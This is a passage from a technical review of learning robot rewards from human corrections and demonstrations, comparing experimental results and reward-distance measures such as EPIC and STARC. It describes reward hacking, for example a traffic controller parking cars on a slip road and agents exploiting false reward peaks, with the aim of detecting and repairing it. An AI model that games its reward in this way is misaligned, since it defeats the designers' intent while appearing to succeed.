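Allowing for noise doesn't help much. With β = 1, someone with the true reward would choose the corrected path over the best one only about once in 440,000 times, so the learner would still assign almost no probability to the true weights.

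It would be fairer to compare the correction only with paths that begin where the person took over. This would remove the penalty for the robot's earlier mistakes, but it would still assume that the person found the best recovery, and participants in the Q-OIL experiments often did not.

### Comparing the moments before and after

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turn corrections into comparisons instead of treating them as optimal. They use 876 corrections from the same 120 people, all from the first 90% of the robot's path, to learn a function V that scores how good the person considers each state.

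Some comparisons cover the period after the intervention, when the corrected path should score higher than the path the robot had planned. One version compares the average scores of the two paths. Another divides both paths into 30 points and compares them point by point.

Other comparisons come from before the intervention and depend on a guess about what the person was thinking. The simplest guess is that the robot's behaviour looked worse and worse until the person stepped in, so each state should score higher than the next. The alternative is that it looked better and better up to some peak, then worse. Nobody observes the peak, so the algorithm alternates between estimating where it was and refitting V.

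The probability of each preference is

P(a over b) = N((V(a) − V(b))/σ)

where N is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the amount of noise. This works much like the Bradley-Terry model, with a slightly different curve.

Wang and Fitzgerald tested V by using it to infer which position the person wanted the robot to reach, and to forecast how long it would be until they stepped in. These are the results from the stage of the experiment that selected the best versions, where lower is better in both columns:

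| Source of the comparisons | Error in the inferred goal (KL divergence) | Average forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| After: point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Before: steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before: peak, then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

The way people corrected the robot gave the most information about the goal, and the moments before a correction gave the most information about its timing. Wang and Fitzgerald then trained one function on the point-by-point comparisons and another on the steady decline, and used them together. Together, the functions had the lowest error for goals and came close to the best result for forecasting, but they were not significantly better than the stronger function alone on either test.

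These functions were neural networks. When V was instead a weighted sum of the same features, the point-by-point error for goals rose from 0.073 to 1.574. This suggests that methods that rely on linear rewards, such as SOAP, could also make large errors, although a different set of features might have narrowed the gap.

When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the scores, forecasts got worse with every function except the point-by-point one, so the others captured something about how the person's opinion changed over time. The combination also worked about as well for people whose corrections had not been in the training data.

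It outperformed an adaptation of MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning), a method that learns a policy from both the timing and the content of interventions. MILE assumes that people step in when they expect their own preferred behaviour to beat the robot's by more than some threshold. The adaptation, MILE-2V, replaces the two policies with two scoring functions, V_h for the person's preferences and V_r for what they expect of the robot:

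P(intervention) = N((V_h(current state) − expected V_r − c)/σ)

where c is the threshold. It had significantly higher errors on both tests, and its goal inference got worse with unfamiliar people. The comparison says little about the original MILE, which learns policies. The formula for the adaptation also looks odd, because a current state that the person likes more makes an intervention more likely. This may have put it at a disadvantage.

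Another limitation is that the goal test measures whether V can recognize the goal behind a new correction, which is easier than scoring every motion a robot might try. During training, Wang and Fitzgerald gave the algorithm the correct goals and adjusted V to make the observed preferences most plausible for those goals. Errors on the test were low, but Wang and Fitzgerald never used V to plan or train a robot's behaviour, so it is unknown whether a robot that tried to maximize V would need fewer corrections.

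## What reinforcement learning achieves with the recovered rewards

In an early result from 2019, Celemin and Kober trained agents on the rewards they had recovered for the simulated cart and pole and the camera-tracking robot arm. They wanted the agents to learn reasonably well, but did not expect them to learn faster or perform better than agents trained on a reward written by an engineer.

Four rewards were compared on each task: the engineered reward, the SOAP reward, and rewards from the two versions of Relative Entropy IRL described earlier. The plain version used only the COACH episodes, and the ranked version also used the teacher's verdicts.

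### Balancing the pole without the teacher

For each reward and each set of conditions, Celemin and Kober ran reinforcement learning 50 times, with 1,000 episodes per run. The first test used the same conditions as the teaching. Agents trained on the SOAP reward or the ranked IRL reward reached about 80% of the performance of agents trained on the engineered reward. Agents trained on the SOAP reward performed slightly better than those trained on the ranked IRL reward, and agents trained on the plain IRL reward performed worse than both.

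The taught policy could already balance the pole in those conditions, so the tests where it failed are more interesting. In two of them, agents that learned from scratch did slightly better with a recovered reward than with the engineered one. This happened with SOAP when the cart started at a different position, and with ranked IRL when it started with a different velocity.

Celemin and Kober then repeated these two tests with agents that started from the taught policy. That policy no longer worked, so at first these agents dropped the pole almost immediately, but they improved quickly and ended well ahead of the agents that had started from scratch. SOAP and ranked IRL performed about equally well here, and both beat plain IRL by more than 40%.

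One of the last two tests doubled the pole's mass, and the other doubled the cart's. With the heavier pole, SOAP and ranked IRL both produced better policies than the engineered reward, and plain IRL produced worse ones. The heavier cart gave similar results, and the engineered reward fell well behind when agents started from the taught policy. That head start could explain the difference if the agents trained on the engineered reward started from scratch.

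The engineered reward gives one point per step whether the pole leans by 1 degree or by 10, so an agent learns which position is safer only from later falls. A reward based on the pole's angle can score the two positions differently right away. This could explain why the learned reward did better than the engineered one at keeping the pole up in the new conditions, but not why the engineered reward did better in the original ones. Celemin and Kober don't say which features the cart's reward used, which makes the question hard to settle.

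### What fifty runs can't average out

Fifty runs are enough to average out most of the randomness in reinforcement learning, but not the variation in teaching, because all 50 used a reward from the same two teaching runs, one for each starting state. Another teacher, or the same teacher on another day, would have produced different episodes and therefore different weights. The cart experiment is thus a single observation of whether corrections reliably lead to a good reward.

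The result also provides little evidence about how corrections compare with demonstrations. Plain IRL did worst, but its "expert" demonstration was a non-expert's last practice episode. Celemin and Kober could have taken expert demonstrations from an agent that had mastered the task with the engineered reward, but they did not try this. Their result does support the narrower claim they set out to test, that the record of a COACH session contains enough information to build a usable reward.

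The comparison between the two versions of IRL is better controlled, because they used the same episodes and expert and differed only in the ranking. The ranked version performed almost as well as SOAP, so most of SOAP's lead over plain IRL probably came from knowing which episodes were better rather than from its formula. If the teacher said "better" after every episode, the ranks just numbered the episodes in order, and even the teacher's verdicts were unnecessary.

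### Tracking an object with two joints locked

In the camera-tracking task, the engineered reward depended only on how far the object was from the centre of the image. If x and y are the object's coordinates, running from −1 to 1, the reward at each step was

r = −100·√(x² + y²)

An object in the centre scores 0 and an object in a corner scores about −141.

The 40 teaching episodes contained about 13 minutes of motion. Celemin and Kober then ran reinforcement learning with two of the arm's seven joints locked. They did 20 runs with each reward, and each run lasted 100 episodes.

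SOAP gave the highest average return, even though the experimenters calculated that return with the engineered reward. No policy can score higher on the engineered reward than the best policy for that reward, so SOAP's advantage must come from agents learning faster or more reliably within 100 episodes. Celemin and Kober suggest that the learned reward was more informative. Reinforcement learning can also be sensitive to the scale and shape of a reward, and they tried only one engineered version, so a different formula for the same goal might have done as well as SOAP.

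The SOAP agents at first got worse, then improved. They got worse because their reward had three valleys, and the corners of the image, which the arm had not visited during teaching, scored higher than those valleys.

Suppose the learned reward is 5 in the centre, −1 in a valley and 0 in a corner, and the valley lies 0.6 from the centre. If an agent lets the object drift from the valley into the corner, the learned reward per step rises by 1, while the engineered reward falls from −60 to −141. Celemin and Kober scored one training run with both rewards. Apart from the first episodes, where false peaks in the learned reward misled the agent, the two curves rose almost in proportion.

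The agents recovered because they eventually found the higher reward in the centre. An agent that explored less might have stayed in a corner.

One training run of 100 episodes amounts to about 33 minutes of motion, more than twice as long as the original teaching. A teacher might have been able to correct the five-jointed arm in less time than reinforcement learning took to retrain it. The learned reward saves the teacher's time, which matters more if the robot has to adapt repeatedly or nobody is available to help.

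### Corrections and demonstrations from the same experts

Metz and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. They simulated six types of feedback:

- ratings of a stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two stretches
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar states and actions
- descriptive preferences, which compare two such groups

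Six of the ten simulated environments involved moving a body, such as a four-legged ant or a humanoid. In one, a robot arm swept an object into a hole, and the other three were driving tasks.

Each dataset started from 10,000 segments of behaviour, up to 50 steps long, from agents at different stages of training. To produce corrections and demonstrations, the software did the following for each segment:

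1. Return the simulator to the state where the segment began.
2. Let each of four expert agents act from there for the same number of steps.
3. Keep the expert run with the highest return, if it beat the original segment.

The same expert run then served as both a demonstration and a correction, and only the run it was compared with differed. If the expert run scored 130, the original 100 and a random run 5, the reward model learned to rank the expert run above the original from the correction, and above the random run from the demonstration.

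Neural networks learned a reward from each type of feedback, using ordinary regression for numerical scores and the Bradley-Terry model for the other types. New agents then trained on the learned rewards, using five datasets and five random seeds. According to the main text, these agents used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the appendix indicates that some used soft actor-critic. This difference shouldn't affect comparisons within an environment, where the agents shared settings.

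In three of the ten environments, agents trained on some types of feedback matched the experts. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best. The table gives the experts' scores for the six moving bodies, with the main findings that Metz and colleagues report for each:

| Body | Average expert score | Range across five experts | Findings with learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5,186 | 4,908–5,550 | Averaging all six rewards matched the best single type |
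| Walker | 4,353 | 3,098–5,860 | Averaging all six rewards was no better than a typical single type |
| Swimmer | 330 | 295–359 | Much worse than training on the true reward; demonstrations did best |
| Ant | 4,030 | 3,602–4,306 | Much worse than training on the true reward |
| Hopper | 3,294 | 3,192–3,557 | Fairly robust to errors in the feedback |
| Humanoid | 5,818 | 5,404–6,255 | Close to expert level, particularly with demonstrations |

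Demonstrations stand out in two of these environments, and Metz and colleagues don't single out any environment where corrections did best. In an earlier trial on the half-cheetah, corrections were the worst of five feedback types, and every pair of types without corrections did better than either type alone. That trial had only four runs and used single steps for reward learning. An expert's single step may look much like a learner's in the same state, so corrections may have been less informative there than they would be over 50 steps.

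This is weak evidence that demonstrations are better, but it counts against the idea that corrections have a built-in advantage. Both methods learned from the same expert behaviour, and corrections did not clearly do better even though they also showed exactly which mistake the expert had fixed.

Rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations also correlated less with the true reward than those learned from the other four types. Labels for those four came directly from the true reward, while corrections and demonstrations depended on what the experts happened to do. However, the ant and humanoid results described earlier show that this correlation poorly predicts how well agents will perform.

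Metz and colleagues also trained a policy by behavioural cloning, copying the experts' actions from about 500,000 state-action pairs. They don't discuss how this policy compared with those trained on the learned rewards. The comparison is important because they trained and tested every agent in the same environment, where a learned reward may have no advantage over copying.

### Errors in the feedback

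To imitate human mistakes in corrections, Metz and colleagues added random noise to the returns of both segments and swapped the preference if the noise reversed their order. Suppose the noise on each return has a standard deviation of 50. If the original segment scored 390 and the expert's scored 400, the noise reverses their order about 44% of the time. If the original scored 100, this happens in about one of every 90,000 corrections.

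Moderate noise made the reward models less accurate but sometimes improved the agents trained on them, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise makes the model less likely to give too much weight to pairs of nearly equal quality. Noise often affected performance surprisingly little across all types of feedback, although the swimmer was more sensitive to it than the hopper or the half-cheetah.

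Demonstrations received a different kind of noise, which slightly altered the recorded states and actions. An altered demonstration still shows mostly expert behaviour and counts as better than random, whereas a swapped correction trains the model to rate the learner's behaviour above the expert's. The same noise setting therefore doesn't represent the same amount of human error, so the experiment doesn't show which type of feedback a careless teacher would degrade more.

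Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise is simplistic and may underestimate human error. People misclick and misunderstand instructions even when the right answer is obvious, but this noise almost never produces errors in those cases.

### How far the simulated teachers are from people

The simulated corrections need a teacher who can take over at any moment and perform the next 50 steps expertly. Correcting 10,000 segments would also take almost seven hours of continuous control at 20 steps a second, whereas teaching the camera-tracking arm took 13 minutes.

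The demonstrations were also unusual because the experts started wherever the learner had got to, including in situations that were already going wrong. People normally demonstrate a task from the beginning and do it well, so the learner rarely sees how to recover from a mistake. Starting from the learner's situation gave demonstrations one of the usual advantages of corrections. Metz and colleagues could also choose the comparison that worked best for demonstrations, but they had no such choice for corrections.

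Evidence from real teachers suggests that details like these can change which method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by how well they did with people supervising, and then with each of three simulated supervisors. One stepped in when the robot's progress stalled, one reacted to individual bad actions, and one stepped in at random. Only the progress-based supervisor produced exactly the same ranking as people. The researchers had tuned it on real interventions, which probably helped. The algorithms learned from a task reward as well as from interventions, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to reward learning, but it gives good reason not to trust a ranking of feedback types based on a single simulated teacher.

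### Head-to-head tests on robot arms

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) compared corrections and demonstrations within one method. The robot learns a neural-network reward by comparing what the person did with slightly distorted versions of it, assuming the person would have chosen a distorted version if it were better. Because a correction replaces part of the robot's motion, it should also score higher than that part.

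After learning a reward, the robot calculates the trajectory that maximizes it. Mehta and Losey avoided reinforcement learning because trial and error is slow and can be unsafe when a person is touching the robot. Their results therefore measure how useful the learned rewards are for planning.

Fifteen simulated people each gave a robot arm six inputs to teach it to carry coffee close to a table or keep it away from a laptop. The arm's shortfall on the true reward was smaller after six corrections than after six demonstrations. A mix of two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences did better than six inputs of any one or two types (p < 0.05).

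Timing may explain why corrections appeared to do better. The robot received all six demonstrations before it updated its reward, whereas each correction responded to its latest attempt. Mehta and Losey themselves attribute the difference to timing. To separate the effect of timing from that of feedback type, one could let the demonstrator watch the robot's latest attempt before each new demonstration.

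A behavioural cloning baseline did about as well as a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the reward learned from corrections, and better than one trained on the reward learned from demonstrations. On tasks that don't change, training on a learned reward again had no clear advantage over behavioural cloning.

Mehta and Losey then recruited 15 real participants, who each taught the robot one of three tasks using four methods in turn. With the new method, participants gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. With behavioural cloning and adversarial IRL, they could choose between demonstrations and corrections. After two demonstrations, the robot was still so far from the intended task that participants kept demonstrating the whole task, since correcting part of a trajectory is useful only once the rest is roughly right.

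The new method came closer to the ideal trajectory than adversarial IRL on all three tasks, but it significantly beat behavioural cloning on only one. The study doesn't show which feature of the new method helped. Participants taught it with a mixture of inputs, never with corrections alone, and it planned its motion, while adversarial IRL had to train a policy by trial and error and received only six demonstrations, which is very little data for a method of that kind.

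Another simulation compared a neural-network reward with a linear reward, the kind SOAP uses, which is a weighted sum of features. Ten simulated people gave the robot one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robot had all the relevant features, the linear reward did as well as the network or better. When one was missing, the network did better on two of the three tasks, and with no features it did better on all three. SOAP had exactly the features that the camera-tracking task required, so its results there probably show the best case for a linear reward.

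### The number and choice of corrections

Whether corrections or demonstrations are more informative also depends on how many the learner gets. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* measures informativeness by the range of reward weights that remain possible after teaching. With five inputs of each type in a small grid world, demonstrations left the smallest range. With unlimited inputs, corrections left a smaller range than demonstrations, and comparisons between arbitrary trajectories left the smallest.

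The same work tested how well the recovered rewards transferred to new layouts. It used two kinds of grid world, each with 50 layouts that shared a true reward, and kept ten layouts for testing. A simulated teacher that knew the true reward chose the training layouts and inputs. When it chose those that ruled out the most alternatives to that reward, the recovered rewards led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour on the new layouts, whether the inputs were demonstrations or corrections. When it chose the same number of inputs at random, every type of feedback did worse.

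In these grids, the choice of teaching situations mattered more than the choice between corrections and demonstrations. But corrections needed more variety. The selected corrections came from an average of 6.9 layouts, compared with 4.9 for demonstrations. Celemin and Kober used only two starting states for the cart, which therefore probably limited what could be learned about the reward from their sessions. A human teacher can't calculate which situations would be most informative, but a designer could at least vary them.

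### Real corrections with a separate reward

Reinforcement learning can make good use of real people's corrections when the reward comes from a source other than the corrections. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, started with a humanoid robot that could do most of each of three precise tasks but often failed at the last moment. For each task, a person corrected the robot during eight to ten attempts.

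One method trained the robot to reproduce those corrections. The other, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), used them only to learn when the robot needed help and which combinations of joint movements tended to provide it. Reinforcement learning then found the actual adjustments by trial and error, using a reward for completing the task. Each method had 12 attempts per task:

| Task | Successes without corrections | Successes copying corrections | Successes with ARC |
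|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker into a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying the corrections made the robot worse at stacking trays than it was without them. The difference between copying and ARC is large for the trays but only two successes out of 12 for the marker, which could easily be chance.

ARC's better results than the copying method may not be due entirely to reinforcement learning. ARC adjusted the arm only in the two or three directions that people's corrections had mostly used, while the copying method could move all seven joints independently. Singh and colleagues also trained a copying method with ARC's restrictions. This version predicted much larger adjustments than ARC in the same situations, but they don't report how often it completed the tasks.

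In ARC, a person supplied the corrections but not the reward. Wang and Fitzgerald learned scoring functions from real people's corrections but did not train a robot to maximize them.

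## Checking a recovered reward before relying on it

A reward function can predict a teacher's judgements accurately and still be a bad target for reinforcement learning. The teaching data covers only the states the learner visited during the session, but training moves the agent towards the states where the learned reward is highest, which may not be among them.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a simulated motorway on which a program controls some of the cars. The program is rewarded for a high average speed, so it parks its cars on the slip road to keep other vehicles from joining. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out that human drivers hardly ever stop on the slip road, so data from ordinary driving would not reveal the problem.

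### A small average error can hide a large mistake

Suppose a robot can carry a cup along its usual route or over a laptop. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true reward is 0.5 for the usual route and 0 for the laptop route. The learned reward is also 0.5 for the usual route, but it is 1 for the laptop route.

The learned reward's mean squared error falls as trips across the laptop become rarer in the teaching data. The error is 0.01 if one trip in 100 crossed the laptop, and 0.0001 if one in 10,000 did. In both cases, the trained robot always crosses the laptop and loses 0.5 per trip.

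If a rare choice makes up 1/C of the data, and the learned reward is off by δ on that choice and correct on all others, the mean squared error is ε = δ²/C. The error on the rare choice can therefore be as large as √(Cε) when the mean squared error is ε.

*CriticHack* (2026), which tests rewards computed from robot camera images, credits Fluri and colleagues (2025) with the general point that low prediction error need not mean low regret, or shortfall from the best policy, after training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a version of this for single decisions. Whatever learning method one uses, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least

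(1/48) · (√(Cε) + R_max·√(C·log₂|F| / N))

Here N is the number of labelled examples, R_max is the largest possible reward, F is a finite set of candidate reward functions, and ε is the mean squared error of the best candidate. The data comes from a fixed policy that takes the rarer of two actions with probability 1/C. The proof also requires N ≥ C·log₂|F| and ε ≤ R_max²/(32C).

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. The guaranteed loss can be small. With C = 100, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the first term contributes only about 0.002. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and the problem on which the method fails can change with N, so the theorem doesn't show that any one problem stays unsolvable as data accumulates.

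If the learned reward is never wrong by more than δ, choosing the action with the highest learned reward loses at most 2δ of true reward per decision. But a teaching session can't establish such a limit for actions that nobody tried.

### Training new agents on a finished reward

Many methods train an agent while fitting the reward, and researchers then report how well that agent performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward and trained new agents on it from scratch.

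McKinney and colleagues used software-generated preferences to train a simulated half-cheetah to run. They varied how long this original agent trained between rounds of feedback, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on its reward ran worse. This is probably because a well-trained agent supplies mostly good runs to compare, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour every new agent starts with. This is a reason to keep the early failures from a COACH session.

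Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, found a similar gap in a maze where a point must get round a wall to a goal. They learned rewards from numerical labels, from preferences between trajectories, and by adversarial IRL, the method Fu and colleagues used for the ant. These are average returns under the true reward, where closer to zero is better:

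| Source of the reward | Agent trained with the reward | New agents, same maze | New agents, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | none | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Numerical labels | none | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | none | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

IRL appears to have succeeded if one looks only at the first column of results. The results are evidence for using comparisons rather than demonstrations, but they come from a single maze, and software that knew the true reward supplied all the data. The same IRL method had produced a usable reward for the ant.

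Learning a reward from preferences doesn't prevent the problem either. McKinney and colleagues built a world of two rooms joined by a doorway, where an agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agent rarely went outside, so the data hardly constrained the reward there, and the reward network sometimes gave outside states a high value by accident. Some new agents trained on the learned reward did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When they averaged five networks trained on resampled data, these accidental high values shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues caution that this fix might not work on larger tasks.

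Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested how long a reward stays safe. They repaired faulty rewards using simulated preferences, then trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. The policies for motorway driving and pandemic restrictions stayed as good or improved, but the policy for giving insulin to diabetic patients eventually got worse.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

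Testing a recovered reward by training a new policy on it is slow, and a bad result may be caused by the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than the reward. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy.

A plain numerical comparison would exaggerate some differences. Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Potential shaping, described earlier with the corridor, gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. EPIC removes the shaping by replacing each reward with

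R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the brackets are randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a cup is either upright or tilted, and the reward is 1 for each step that ends with the cup upright. Let γ be 0.5, and let the shaping potential be 4 when the cup is upright and 0 when it is tilted.

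| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright to upright | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Upright to tilted | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Tilted to upright | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Tilted to tilted | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the first row, the shaped reward averages −2.5 over steps from upright and −0.5 over all steps, so the calculation is −1 + 0.5 × (−2.5) + 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Without standardizing, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.6 and a distance of 0.45. Standardizing them reduces the distance to 0.

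Gleave and colleagues proved that for finite sets of states and actions

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards. K measures coverage: no transition may be more than K times as common under either reward's best policy as it is in the data used for the comparison. The bound holds even if the dynamics change, as long as the data still covers what the agents do. It can be very loose. If every reward is +1 or −1, γ is 0.99 and K is 10, a distance of 0.01 gives a limit of 160, when the best and worst conceivable returns are only 200 apart.

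To show the effect of poor coverage, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for the maze. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Measured on an expert's runs, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005, lower than for any of the learned rewards, but new agents trained on it scored −30.4. The problem showed up when the distance was measured on a mixture of expert and random runs, which gave 0.397.

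Later measures try to fix other weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates a learned reward on transitions far from its training data, where its values are unreliable. The paper's measure, DARD, uses the environment's dynamics to choose more realistic transitions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of measures that also ignore how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, provided the average is the same. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically, and it gives upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC measure.

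STARC requires estimates of the value of each state, which take a lot of computation in large environments and can be noisy. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, though the measure still ranked the five rewards they tested correctly. Small samples also cause problems. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note that on a 10-by-10 grid, EPIC's formula refers to at least 10,000 transitions, while an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. They developed a version that handles missing transitions better.

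The larger obstacle for someone teaching a robot is that all these measures need a true reward to compare with. Without one, they can only show whether two recovered rewards agree, for example those from two teachers, and both could share a mistake. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward with a person's rankings instead. If there are no ties, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

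(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / (all pairs)

Four episodes make six pairs, so a reward that agrees with the teacher on five pairs and disagrees on one scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, those with access to this score chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often. For a reward from SOAP, the teacher should rank episodes that SOAP did not use, preferably including odd behaviour from newly trained agents, because a high score on 20 competent episodes would not have exposed Mirage.

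### A checking procedure

These checks work for a reward from any source, and the cheapest come first.

1. Plot the reward over states that the teaching session missed. For the cart, one could set both velocities to zero and colour a grid of tilts and positions by reward, marking the visited squares. High values elsewhere are suspicious, like those in the corners of the camera-tracking arm's image. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used a related technique, a map of which parts of an image influence the reward. It helped to show that a reward that was nearly correct on its training data would, in a changed grid world, lead an agent to an object that destroys the goal. Plots are hard to read with more than a few state variables. They also don't show how rewards add up, so a reward that makes it profitable to drop the pole early can look sensible in every state.

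2. Train several agents from scratch, with different random seeds and for longer than seems necessary. This finds accidental peaks that no plot happened to include, and rewards that only work for an agent that is already competent. A weak agent may pass because it never discovers the peak. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger policy networks sometimes earned more of a faulty reward and less of the true one, so the test agents should be at least as capable as the final one. If the agents fail, a run on a simple reward known to work, like the cart's engineered reward, shows whether the algorithm is at fault.

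3. Score the agents on something other than the learned reward. For the cart, this could be the number of steps before the pole falls. If the learned return keeps rising while the separate score drops, the agent has probably found an error to exploit. The separate score can be faulty as well. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which tests rewards that language models write and revise, nine policies for humanoid walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. But people watching a video miss things too. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well while at one point pressing on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The two raters' judgements of whether a task was complete had a correlation of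 0.78 with the benchmark on robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on care tasks, where force matters and is hard to see. Raters should therefore have measurements such as force and speed alongside the video.

4. Change the starting states and the dynamics, and retrain. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks C above B. An agent goes to A under either ranking, so no test in the original environment reveals the mistake. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst option. For the cart, blocking the favourite solution could mean doubling the pole's mass or limiting the force of the push. This check can only find errors that matter under the changes someone thought of.

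5. Show the teacher the runs in which an agent exploited the reward, refit the reward with the new feedback, and repeat the earlier checks. The teacher can only reject behaviour that looks wrong, and a repair can introduce a new error somewhere else.

### Repairing the reward

If no teacher is available, a designer can keep the learned reward and restrict the agent instead. *Correlated Proxies* proposes a penalty for visiting states and actions that a trusted policy rarely visits. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty's strength is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the trusted policy. This factor is 0.8 when r is 0.6 and about 0.31 when r is 0.95. Calculating r requires the true reward, so the designer has to guess it. The penalty also works against the purpose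 of learning a reward from a COACH session, because it discourages departures from the taught behaviour, which a robot with locked joints has to make.

Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, adds a learned correction to a faulty hand-written reward. Each round trains an agent on the current reward, collects preferences between the agent's runs and those of a reference policy, and refits the correction. When the reward ranked a pair wrongly, the refit favors lowering the rejected run's reward over raising the preferred run's. After two rounds, the method did better than all the alternatives on three of four tasks and matched the best one on the motorway task. A rival method that collected preferences between pairs of the agent's own runs, selecting pairs whose ranking was uncertain, made less progress. The experiments used simulated preferences over whole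 runs and three random seeds.

After a COACH session, the taught policy could serve as the reference. For example, suppose a SOAP reward gives 5 for time with the object in the centre of the image, −1 for time in a valley and 0 for time in a corner. The taught policy spends 80% of its time in the centre and 20% in a valley, while a new agent stays in a corner. The teacher judges the new run worse, so with α = 2, SOAP's update adds 2 × (0.8, 0.2, −1) to the weights. They become 6.6, −0.6 and −2, so the corner now has the lowest reward. COACH's "more" and "less" signals alone would not change the reward.

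Another demonstration would probably help less than this verdict, because a good demonstrator stays out of the corner and so provides no new example of the mistake. But IRL can also lower the corner's reward without asking the teacher for anything, by adding the new agent's bad run to the sampled trajectories. Having the exploit in the data seems to matter most. The adversarial IRL agents in the maze may not have provided such examples, because an agent that has become competent no longer makes a beginner's mistakes.

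The repair experiments compared different ways of choosing and using preferences. They don't test this argument directly, because they included neither corrections of individual actions nor a condition with extra demonstrations. They do support asking the teacher about the agent's exploits, whichever method is then used to refit the reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if a round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference, provided three conditions hold. The preferences must be error-free and based on how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour, the comparisons must cover every run the two policies can produce, and the repaired reward must agree with all of those comparisons. In a task with continuous states, a teacher who watches a few runs can't cover them all, so an unchanged policy is a reasonable signal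 to stop asking for feedback but doesn't guarantee that the policy is as good as the reference.
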